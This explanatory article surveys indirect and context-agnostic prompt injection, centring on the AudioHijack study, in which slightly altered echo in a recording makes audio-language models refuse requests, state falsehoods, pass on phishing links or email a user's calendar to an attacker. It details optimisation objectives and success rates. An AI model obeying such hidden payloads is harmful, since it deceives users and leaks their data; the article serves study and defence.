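# Attacks on AI assistants that work whatever the user asks

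## How content from outside becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI assistant in which a third party puts instructions into content that the assistant will process for someone else. The content may be a web page, an email, a picture or a sound recording, and the person who gives it to the assistant usually doesn't know that anything is wrong with it. Some of these attacks work only if the user makes a particular request, while others, which researchers call context-agnostic, work whatever the user asks. Both kinds exploit the fact that large language models, the systems that produce an assistant's replies, receive their instructions and the material they have to work on through a single channel.

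### From a recording to a reply

Suppose a user uploads a ten-minute recording of a meeting and types "Summarise this". The assistant's developer has already supplied a system prompt, which users normally do not see. It sets out what the assistant is for, what it must not do and which tools it can use. Software must convert the system prompt, the request and the recording into numbers before the model can process them. This is simple for text. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each.

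Sound takes more steps. *Voxtral* (2025), which documents two open models from Mistral AI, describes one common route. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors per second. A smaller network, the adapter, condenses every four of these into one, leaving 12.5 vectors per second, each covering 80 milliseconds of sound. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) also gives 80 milliseconds per vector for a later model in the family. At this rate, the ten-minute meeting becomes 7,500 vectors, which enter the language model alongside the vectors for the words.

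*GLM-4-Voice* (2024) instead replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed codebook, producing discrete tokens, also at 12.5 per second. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 audio-language models (language models that accept sound as well as text) in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Nine used continuous vectors, three used discrete tokens and one used both. For images, an encoder similarly turns the picture into vectors, and a fusion step joins these to the text, sometimes by placing one after the other, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*.

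In the simplest designs, the model now has one long sequence containing the system prompt, the request and the meeting. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the summary is complete. Sometimes the output is instead a tool call, which is structured text that makes other software act, for example by sending an email or downloading a file. The model also produces tool calls one token at a time, and every earlier token in the sequence can influence each prediction.

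### Why the sequence has no reliable boundary

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or a date, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can't treat anything typed into the field as part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C warns that the comparison is misleading, because a language model has no separate machinery for commands and data and only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

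Developers mark the parts of the sequence with role tags, which show where the system prompt, the user's message and tool output begin and end. They can also add a warning not to obey anything in the data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, because their effect depends on what the model learned to do with them.

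Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured that effect. They inserted a small extra task, such as a question about what a group of crows is called, either into the instructions or into the data the model was supposed to process. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had answered the question. Their score is the share of questions answered as instructions that the model ignored when they appeared in the data. A model that answered 100 questions placed in the instructions, and 60 of the same questions placed in the data, would score 0.4. No model they tested achieved a high score, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. This failure can matter even without an attacker. In one of their examples, a model was summarising messages in a simulated email client.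 A harmless invitation to a team event asked the recipient to confirm by email, and the model issued the call to send the confirmation.

Those models date from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones resist crude injected commands much better. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a plain fake user command in a web page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models they tested. They doubt, however, that the improvement comes from a working boundary. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates which role a piece of text has there. The training texts were identical except for their tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation that included passages of a model's own reasoning. The probe gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning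 with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The style of the passages therefore affected the estimate more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. These experiments concern text, but they suggest why a model can pass a test with familiar attacks and still fail against an unfamiliar one.

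The distinction between content and instructions is even less clear in audio, because developers want spoken words to work as instructions. Mistral AI trained Voxtral on some recordings paired with a typed question about their content, and on others in which the speech was itself the request, including requests that require a tool. The same sentence in the same voice may therefore be content to summarize in one conversation and a legitimate instruction in another.

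Whether a perfect boundary is possible at all is a theoretical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that it is not, so long as trusted and untrusted text share one representation. Their argument starts from the fact that a word has the same initial vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If a detector has to judge from a vector alone where the text came from, and both sources are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce vectors with identical distributions and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. The untrusted vectors also enter the calculation that leads to a tool call, since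 the model forms a weighted sum over all positions:

(weighted sum over trusted positions) + (weighted sum over untrusted positions)

Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, while the same content can take endlessly many forms.

The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the two distributions overlap deeper in the network, where context has already changed the vectors. They show that nobody can guarantee that two inputs with the same meaning will always lead to the same decision about tools, refusals and memory. This property is not the same as resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every injected command in every possible form would have it. The result does cover two recordings that sound alike to people but lead a model to different actions. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply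 to systems in which software outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries different wordings or disguises until the model gives an answer that its safety training should prevent. Direct prompt injection is a broader term for any attack by a user who controls the whole input, for instance a customer who types instructions that override the developer's. Chen and colleagues treat the jailbreak as its typical form, while other writers treat the two as separate.

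In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never use the assistant. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score applicants' CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter, who is the victim, delivers the attack by giving the model the CV. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and co-authors, described and named this form of attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person prompting a model was its user. The paper showed that an attacker could work remotely by placing prompts in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion systems and the group's own test applications. The possible consequences it listed included data theft, self-spreading prompts and control over which other services the application called.

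A third-party attacker controls the carrier, an ordinary-looking recording, image or document, and hides in it the payload, the part that causes the unwanted behaviour. The attacker cannot see or change the user context, which is the user's request and the surrounding conversation. The payload also has to escape notice, because the user may be listening to the recording or looking at the image. In one respect, though, the attacker's task is easier than a jailbreaker's. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous topics offers little protection, because the unwanted behaviour may be something like sending an email to the wrong address, which need not involve any harmful text.

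### Payloads that are not words

Hidden text in a CV is still ordinary language that a careful reader could find. But sound and images can carry an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that alters a model's output while people notice little or nothing.

A toy model shows how an attacker can alter a sound to control a model's output. Suppose a sound consists of three numbers, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1. The model multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2 and adds the results, which gives −0.35. It produces an honest summary if the total is below zero and what the attacker wants if the total is above zero. The gradient lists how strongly the total responds to a small increase in each number, and in this simple model it is just the weights. The attacker therefore raises the first and third numbers and lowers the second, each by 0.01. The total rises by 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.015,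 far too little to bring it above zero. But a second of digital speech commonly contains 16,000 numbers. If their weights had an average size of 0.5 and the total were still −0.35, changing each number by only 0.00005 would add 0.00005 × 0.5 × 16,000 = 0.4. The total would then be 0.05, and the model would produce what the attacker wants.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this reasoning into a general recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

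η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights and J the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The perturbation η moves every number in x by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Real networks are not linear like the toy model, but the paper's hypothesis was that they are close enough to linear for the method to work. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack works whatever the reason for this weakness, which researchers still disagree about. Some attribute it to how close a model's decision boundary is to ordinary inputs, regardless of the number of dimensions.

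An attacker targeting an assistant usually wants it to produce one particular output. The attacker adjusts the perturbation in many small steps to lower the model's loss on that output, while limiting the perturbation's size to keep it inconspicuous. This is harder than fooling an image classifier because the target is a whole sequence of tokens and the model's output also depends on the user's request, which the attacker does not know.

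To compute a gradient, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. Anyone can have this for models with published weights, such as Voxtral. An attacker without it can send the model many inputs and learn from its answers, or rely on transfer, where an attack built against one model also works on another. *Explaining and Harnessing* credits Szegedy and colleagues with the early finding that the same altered image often misled classifiers with different architectures, or classifiers trained on different parts of the training data. Chen and colleagues, whose attack on audio-language models requires white-box access, defend the assumption by pointing out that many providers publish their models or release close relatives of their commercial ones. This fairly describes part of the market, but it doesn't establish how well an attack transfers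 to a closed model with no published relative.

The research is also uneven. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio. Sixteen of the 65 assumed only white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's internals, while 36 assumed the attacker had no knowledge of them.

### What tool calls add

An assistant that can only write replies can deceive its user with a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site, but the user still has to believe the reply or click the link. If the assistant can call tools, an attack may not need the user to do either. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt, the model produces a call in the expected format, and the surrounding software runs it with whatever permissions the user or developer has granted. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a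 program with privileges that acts on behalf of someone who has none. David C therefore advises developers to assess the damage as if they had given the attacker direct access to the tools.

The severity depends on which tools are combined. A tool that reads a calendar is fairly harmless by itself, as is one that sends email, but together they give an attacker a way to steal private information. The danger extends beyond test systems to products in everyday use. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nassi and colleagues (2025) in which an email invitation could let an attacker locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler. The targets were Google's Gemini web and mobile applications and Google Assistant, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*.

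## What it means for an attack not to depend on the request

Someone who hides a payload in a meeting recording has to finish the work before the user asks for a summary, a translation or a list of decisions. In a context-agnostic attack, not knowing which it will be costs the attacker little. Let x be the content with the payload in it, c the user context, M(x, c) the model's response and B the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack is context-agnostic if one fixed x satisfies

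P( M(x, c) shows B ) ≥ 1 − δ, for c drawn at random from C

Here C is a range of user contexts that the attacker never sees, and δ is the highest failure rate at which the attack still counts as successful. The attacker may use other requests while building x, but success is measured only on new ones. Chen and colleagues define their attack on audio-language models in a similar way, and add that the altered recording must sound like the original. That condition concerns concealment, since a loud spoken command in the middle of a recording could also be context-agnostic.

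Saying that an attack "works whatever the user asks" means little without the range of requests, the behaviour the attack is meant to cause and how often that behaviour occurs. The behaviour must also be rarer without the payload. If a model already declines 20% of requests about a clean recording, a "decline everything" payload will seem to work at least 20% of the time. For this reason, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), a study of jailbreaks, reports the difference between the success rates with and without the attack text.

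### From pictures to prompts

The definition has its origin in work on image classifiers. Attackers used to compute a separate perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would change the label k(x) of most pictures x:

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, with the size of v below a set limit

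"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes an algorithm that searches for a single perturbation, v, that changes a network's labels for many different pictures. The algorithm goes through a sample of pictures one by one. If adding v leaves a picture's label unchanged, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push the picture across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v if it has become too large. It stops once v changes the labels of enough pictures in the sample. Perturbations computed this way for six networks changed between 78% and 94% of the labels on 50,000 new pictures. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still changed more than 30%.

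The attacker could not choose the new label. Most pictures received one of a few labels that emerged from the computation, so this kind of attack is no use to someone who wants an assistant to send a particular email.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, carried the idea over to text and added a chosen target. They fixed a short string of words, let the text around it vary, and searched for the string with the lowest average loss on the output they wanted:

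minimise over s: average over texts t of L(ỹ, f(s; t))

In this formula, s is the string, f the model, ỹ the chosen output and L the loss. One experiment used models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A single extra word cut accuracy by about 90 percentage points on pairs where the second sentence did follow. On contradictory pairs, the best words the group found lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. The group also tested GPT-2, a model that writes free text. They thought it impossible to force one specific text after every input, because a good language model continues grammatically from whatever the user wrote, so they settled for output with similar content.

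Five years later, research on universal goal hijacking aimed for exactly what they had ruled out, the same reply word for word whatever the prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, placed the payload S in outside data and let both the request I and the document D vary:

minimise over S: sum over requests Iₙ and documents Dₘ of J( Iₙ + Dₘ + S )

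J is the loss on the reply they wanted, and the plus signs join texts. They built the payload from five examples and tested it on a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model gave exactly that reply in 81% of tests across seven tasks.

In *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept a suffix and a target reply the same while varying the user's prompt. They too counted only exact matches as successes, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. On 1,000 new prompts, their suffixes succeeded about 91% of the time against Llama 2, averaged over ten target replies, and between 81% and 85% against three other models. Their suffix comes directly after the user's words, where a third party who controls only a document cannot write. Liu and colleagues' arrangement is therefore closer to indirect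 prompt injection.

Huang and colleagues also show that an attack's independence from the request comes more from the variety of the requests used to build it than from their number. When they optimised a suffix for one prompt, it worked on 0.6% of the test prompts, averaged over 50 attempts. Optimising for 50 prompts that all asked for much the same health advice raised the figure only to 5%. With 50 varied prompts and the same target reply it was 92.6%, and with 20 varied prompts it was 87%. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in audio, where recordings built for one request did much worse on new requests than recordings built for many.

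### Average success and worst-case success

Huang and colleagues' formal definition requires the suffix to work for all prompts in the range, but they measure the share of 1,000 prompts on which it works. Chen and colleagues likewise write of hijacking a model regardless of context, and report success rates over samples of requests. A finite test can only cover a sample, but a high average success rate is still a weaker result than the definition requires.

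Suppose that a recording succeeds with 94 of 100 new requests. If those requests are independent random draws from the range, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.94, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.97. This interval is for the average over all requests, so the success rate for a particular kind of request can fall far outside it. If translations made up 5% of the requests, the payload could fail on every one of them, work 99% of the time on everything else, and still average 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

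A test can also miss a whole class of requests. If a class makes up 1% of the range, a random sample of 100 requests has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of containing none of it. Even if an attack works on all 100, its failure rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. These figures apply only to the range from which the requests were sampled. Chen and colleagues built and tested their recordings with requests from the same two collections, so their results are less informative about users who ask for something quite different.

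Liu and colleagues' results show that an average can obscure large differences. They tested attacks with three aims: the same reply every time, fixed content followed by the answer the user wanted, and a relevant answer with the attacker's content worked into it. The table gives the share of replies that matched the chosen content exactly for the first aim, and the share that contained it for the other two.

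| User's task | Same reply every time | Fixed content, then the answer | Content worked into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 84% | 14% | 70% |
| Correcting grammar | 92% | 52% | 30% |
| Detecting hateful content | 96% | 16% | 14% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72% | 10% | 64% |
| Judging sentiment | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Detecting spam | 92% | 50% | 10% |
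| Summarising | 36% | 68% | 32% |
| Average | 81% | 37% | 39% |

For the first aim, the average rate was 81%, but the rate for summaries was only 36%, and summaries are probably the most common request people make about a long document. Liu and colleagues left the summarising instruction out of their training examples, which may partly explain the lower rate. It can't fully explain it, because summarising was the easiest task for the second aim. An attacker who reaches thousands of users with different requests may be satisfied with the average, but a company whose product mainly summarises meetings should look at the rate for summaries.

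### Requests, carriers, models and time

Researchers call attacks "universal" in more than one sense. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, says universal perturbations are so named because they work across images, not across models. Meade and colleagues use the word in their title to mean success across models. Many of their attack texts worked on new requests to the model they were built for, but transferred inconsistently among 13 open models and failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2. An attack's success across requests therefore doesn't show that it will work on other models.

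Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both properties for images. The perturbation they computed for a network called VGG-19 changed 78% of that network's labels and between 54% and 74% of labels on five other networks. The one they computed for GoogLeNet changed 79% of labels on GoogLeNet but 39% to 46% on the others. They called their perturbations "doubly universal" only "to some extent", a qualification justified by the weaker transfer from GoogLeNet.

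An attacker may also want to reuse a payload in another carrier, such as a different document or recording. This is easy with ordinary text, which anyone can paste into another document, and Liu and colleagues designed their payload to work in different documents. Chen and colleagues compute each perturbation for one particular recording. The altered recording may work with many requests, but the attacker has to repeat the computation for each new recording.

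Transferring an attack from one picture to another can destroy most of its effect. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) computed images meant to make small vision-language models produce a chosen phrase, varying the question so that the images would work across requests. They then used a second network to transfer the signal from each image to seven ordinary pictures. In 6,615 comparisons between replies to the clean and altered pictures, 66.4% of the replies changed noticeably. Only 50 replies (0.76%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed reply as a success would therefore give a rate almost 90 times as high as counting only replies with related content. Liu and Lao attribute part of this gap to the transfer step, which tended to lose the exact wording. The study is small, and the altered pictures had no effect on one of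 the four models.

An attack that works whatever the user asks may still stop working over time. Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker with a universal payload needs no access to the model at the moment of the attack, so the attacker can prepare the payload in advance and leave it somewhere. Whether it still works a year later depends on which model reads it then. If the provider has replaced the model, the payload has to transfer to the new one, even if users' requests haven't changed. The success rates above don't show how long a payload would last, because the researchers did not test the same payload on successive versions of a product.

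### Hard cases

A plain sentence that tells the model to ignore its task and print a fixed message can be written without any computation, though a careful reader would notice it. It refers to no particular request, so it is context-agnostic if it works often enough, but few such sentences meet a demanding threshold for success. Huang and colleagues put such a sentence after 1,000 prompts. The model printed the message 6.3% of the time when it was a fake security warning with a link to a fraudulent site, and 39.9% of the time when it was a harmless remark about water. Both commands were given in the same way, so the success rate depends on the behaviour the attacker wants as well as on the payload. Liu and colleagues, who used only malicious goals, recorded a success rate of zero for all three handwritten methods they tried.

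Suppose a payload takes effect only when the user wants a summary. It is context-specific if it needs the exact words "Summarise this", but context-agnostic over summaries if it works for every phrasing of the request, from "give me the main points" to "what did I miss?". Wallace and colleagues built attacks of this intermediate kind for models that answer questions about a paragraph. They made separate strings for "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions, each meant to work for any paragraph and any question of its type. The measured success rate of such a payload depends on the mix of requests in the test. If 30% of the requests are for summaries, a payload that always works on summaries scores 30%, but it scores 100% if all of them are. The 100% figure is the relevant one for a payload in a recording that people will mostly want summarised.

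A payload can also let the model do what the user asked and add something, such as a link after an accurate summary. The attacker's chosen behaviour is the addition, so the attack meets the definition if the addition appears whatever the user asks, even though the rest of the reply changes with the request. Liu and colleagues' second and third aims are of this type, and their average success rates were 37% and 39%, compared with 81% for a fixed reply. When Liu and colleagues also required the reply to address the user's request, as judged by GPT-4, the averages fell only to 35% and 34%. Most of the successful attacks therefore gave the user a relevant reply, and so less reason to suspect anything.

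A payload that takes effect only once the user writes "thanks" is harder to classify. The attack may not depend on the first request, but it does depend on the conversation, which is also part of the user context. It is context-agnostic across conversations in which the word appears and fails in all others. It is also a delayed-trigger attack, because the model reads the payload at one point and acts on it later. A tester who tried 100 different opening requests and stopped after the first reply to each would record no successes.

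## How one audio clip is made to override any request

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack, their attack on audio-language models, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They knew of only one earlier attempt to hide instructions for an assistant in a sound. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered pictures and recordings so that two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, produced text the attacker had chosen, though only PandaGPT accepted sound.

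Adding the command to the input, for instance by mixing a spoken sentence into a recording, had no effect on these models. Another idea was to alter the recording until its vector matched that of a written command. This is difficult because the sound encoder and the language model's word vectors were trained separately, so there may be no recording whose vector is close to that of a given sentence. PandaGPT's encoder also condenses a whole recording into one vector, the size of a single token's vector in the language model. The group succeeded by choosing a reply and computing an adversarial perturbation that made the model produce it.

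In one example, PandaGPT answered a question about a recording with a phishing message, which tries to lure the user to a fraudulent site. In another, which the group called dialog poisoning, the altered recording makes the model begin its reply with a statement that it will follow a certain instruction. The statement stays in the conversation history, so the model processes it again with every later question and tends to follow the instruction. One such recording carried an instruction to mention Italy in every answer. The user can read the statement, and the group did not claim that the attack was stealthy.

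Bagdasaryan and colleagues called these examples proofs of concept and gave no success rates. They noted that an attacker could prepare for a range of plausible questions, but all their audio dialogues began with the same request, to describe the sound. They set no limit on how much an attack could alter the recording. It remained unclear whether an inconspicuous recording could do the same to newer models, whatever the user asked.

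### What the attacker controls

In AudioHijack, the attacker controls only the recording, and the user may type the request or speak it. Chen and colleagues describe several ways for such a recording to reach a model. A user may upload a clip from an online video, or an attacker may join an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing. A self-hosted agent may also fetch a file from a web page or a message without anyone listening to it. In the other cases somebody probably is listening, so the change has to be hard to notice. The attacker also has white-box access to the model.

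Like the 2023 attack, AudioHijack works through the model's output. The group wrote short target replies in six categories: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, taking on a persona and misusing a tool. For tool misuse, the target is either the structured call itself or a sentence that agrees to the action and opens the call, which the model then completes. The recording makes the target's tokens very likely, and once the model has produced them, it continues from them. Because the recording contains no command that the model has to understand, the attack also works on models that can't follow spoken instructions.

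### The objective

The attacker looks for the altered recording x̂ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

average over sample requests c of L( M(x̂, c), r ) + α · ‖x̂ − x_room‖ + β · max( κ − W, 0 )

The first term is the loss on the target reply r, averaged over many sample requests. The second penalizes audible change, measured as how far x̂ has moved from x_room, the original recording with some natural echo added. The third draws the model's attention to the recording, where W is the share of attention the recording receives and κ is the minimum share the attacker wants. α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

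The loss is low only if every token of the reply is likely, given the tokens before it. If each token in a ten-token reply has a probability of 90%, the model produces the whole reply about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per token, it does so about 90% of the time. An attacker who needs an exact web address or a valid tool call therefore has to make every token almost certain, even for requests that were not in the sample.

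### Getting a gradient through the tokeniser

For the nine models that turn sound into continuous vectors, the attacker can compute the gradient of this objective directly. This doesn't work for a model such as GLM-4-Voice, which replaces each stretch of sound with the nearest entry in its codebook, because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same. If a codebook has entries at 0 and 1, for example, sounds that the encoder places at 0.3 and 0.31 both become entry 0. The model's output then doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to improve the clip.

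The solution is to compute the gradient as if the model blended all the entries, each with a weight that falls with its distance from the sound. If the weights are proportional to e^(−distance), entry 1 has 40.1% of the total weight for the sound at 0.3 and 40.6% for the sound at 0.31. The attacker can use this difference to work out which way to change the sound. When the software computes the model's reply, it still picks a single entry, as in normal use. The actual method, Gumbel-Softmax sampling, also adds random noise to the weights. A simpler and more common method copies the gradient across the codebook step as if that step did nothing, but it does not work here because the encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors have different lengths.

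### Why the request and the recording compete

Attention weights determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next token. They add up to 1, so if the recording receives more, the request and the system prompt receive less. Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks had drawn more attention to the recording, while in failed attacks, attention had shifted to a request the attacker had not prepared for.

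The attention term acts on this directly. If the attacker wants the recording to have at least 10% of the attention and it has 6%, the term adds 0.04 × β to the sum. Above 10% it adds nothing, so the search can concentrate on the reply and on concealment. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

The group also compared attacks with and without the attention term, since a correlation between attention and success would not prove that one causes the other. On Voxtral Mini, the smaller of Mistral's two Voxtral models, they built context-specific recordings for one typed and one spoken request, and context-agnostic recordings for many requests. The context-specific recordings produced the intended behaviour for 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour, while the context-agnostic ones stayed above 77%. Adding the attention term raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points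 for the context-specific recordings, but by only 1 to 14 points for the context-agnostic ones. Most of the success therefore comes from preparing for many requests. This preparation also draws attention to the recording, whose share of attention rose during the computation even without the term.

The attacker does not need many sample requests. On Voxtral Mini, the behaviour still appeared in at least 64% of tests with 20, and in more than 85% with 50.

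### A change that sounds like a room

Most adversarial perturbations for sound are extra signals that the attacker adds to the recording, and people tend to hear them as electronic noise. AudioHijack changes the echo instead. In a room, a microphone picks up each sound together with fainter copies that have bounced off the walls:

altered(t) = k₀ · x(t) + k₁ · x(t−1) + k₂ · x(t−2) + …

The numbers k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on give the strength of each copy. The group started from values measured in a real room, divided the recording into short frames, and used the search to adjust the values separately for each frame. They then smoothed the joins and restored the original loudness. The change is made from the recording, so it is loud where the recording is loud and disappears where the recording is silent. Music hid the change best by the group's measure of noise, and they attribute this to the reverberation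 that music already has.

To judge how well the change was hidden in speech, the group measured the signal-to-noise ratio. AudioHijack's was 29.3 decibels, which means the recording had about 850 times the power of the change. The better of two conventional methods reached 22.2 decibels, or about 160 times. On a standard estimate of perceived speech quality, which tops out at about 4.5, AudioHijack scored 3.2 and the better conventional method scored 2.2.

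These figures don't fully support the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title. The group compared AudioHijack's recordings with a version of the original that already had the room echo, so the scores leave out the echo, which is the most audible part of the change. The study also didn't test whether human listeners would notice the change. Someone who knows the original might well notice that it now seems to come from a different room. But many genuine recordings have some echo, so someone hearing an unfamiliar podcast would plausibly have less reason to suspect anything, which is probably all an attacker needs.

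### Results on open models

The main experiment covered 13 open models and ten target replies from the five categories that do not involve tools. For each combination of model and reply, the researchers altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others, for a total of 13,000 tests. Three language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour. Averaged over the models, 84% to 94% of responses did, depending on the category. The target reply appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of responses. The two rates differ partly because some models, especially VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, corrected the falsehood in later responses.

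The 13,000 tests cover only 130 combinations of model and reply, each tested 100 times with the same altered recording. The results are therefore better evidence of how the attack performs across different requests than across different recordings. Request length made little difference, although success dropped slightly for spoken requests longer than 100 tokens.

The attack was less effective on SpeechGPT, where the intended behaviour appeared in only 15% to 42% of responses, compared with averages above 90% for the other models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's codebook, which has 1,000 entries for sound. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, the other two models that rely on codebooks alone, have more than 16,300. A smaller codebook gives the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, and small changes are less likely to change which entry the audio maps to. This explanation fits the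 mechanism, but it is based on one model that also differs from the others in age and design. Nobody has yet varied the codebook size while keeping the rest of a model the same.

Three of the 13 models can use tools. The group gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email, and counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with the right arguments, in valid syntax. Averaged over the three models, the success rate was highest for web searches, at 96%, and lowest, at 79%, for a two-step attack in which the model had to list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker.

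Voxtral Mini completed the two-step attack in 59% of tests. It made the calls in 63% of tests, used valid syntax in 97% of those, and chose the right tool and arguments in 96% of the tests with valid syntax. In most of the failures, the model didn't make the calls. It often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, although the experiment didn't require this.

### Longer recordings

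Meetings and podcasts usually run longer than 15 seconds, so the group took one- to ten-minute clips from recordings of company earnings calls and altered only a 15-second segment of each.

| Length of the clip | Intended behaviour | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 32 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 85% | 61 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 76% | 80 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 73% | 93 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 63% | 103 minutes |
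| 10 minutes | 58% | 107 minutes |

The 15-second altered segment makes up 25% of a one-minute clip but only 2.5% of a ten-minute one, where it has to outweigh far more unaltered sound as well as the request. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip brought the success rate back up to 89%. Longer clips are therefore harder to attack, but altering more of the clip can largely make up for this, at least up to ten minutes, where the group's hardware ran out of memory.

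This test covered only Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and only attacks meant to make it claim that it could hear nothing. Attacks aimed at misusing tools might lose more of their effectiveness. In a separate test on Voxtral Mini, shortening the recording, which gives the attacker less sound to alter, affected attacks aimed at tool calls and phishing links more than those with other aims. Meng Chen, the lead author, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that building the signal takes half an hour, a figure since widely repeated, including by the news site Futurism. It matches the table's time for a one-minute clip on the smallest model, using two data-centre graphics cards.

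### Attacks on Microsoft and Mistral services

The attack's most restrictive requirement is white-box access to the target model. To test how well the attack works without it, Chen and colleagues made recordings using their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, then sent them to three models that Microsoft and Mistral host as paid services. For each category, they selected 50 attempts that had succeeded on the local copy. The table shows the share that also succeeded on the service.

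| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, the attacker already had the same model or a very close relative, so these columns mainly show how well the attack survives a change of setting, such as the provider's unknown format for describing tools. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a much larger language model. The group used recordings made with the local Voxtral Mini against both services, and the average success rate over the six categories fell from 72% on the hosted Voxtral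 Mini to 45% on Voxtral Small. The rate for phishing links fell by the largest proportion, from 52% to 14%, probably because a link is useless unless every token is right, whereas a refusal can take many forms.

The group selected attempts that had worked locally, so an attacker starting from scratch should expect lower rates. The study did not test transfer to a model from an unrelated family, and the paper calls generalisation across families insufficient. It also describes the manipulation of these services as reliable. That is generous for tool misuse, which succeeded 41% to 65% of the time, but even 41% is a high rate for an unauthorised action if an attacker can send the same recording to many people.

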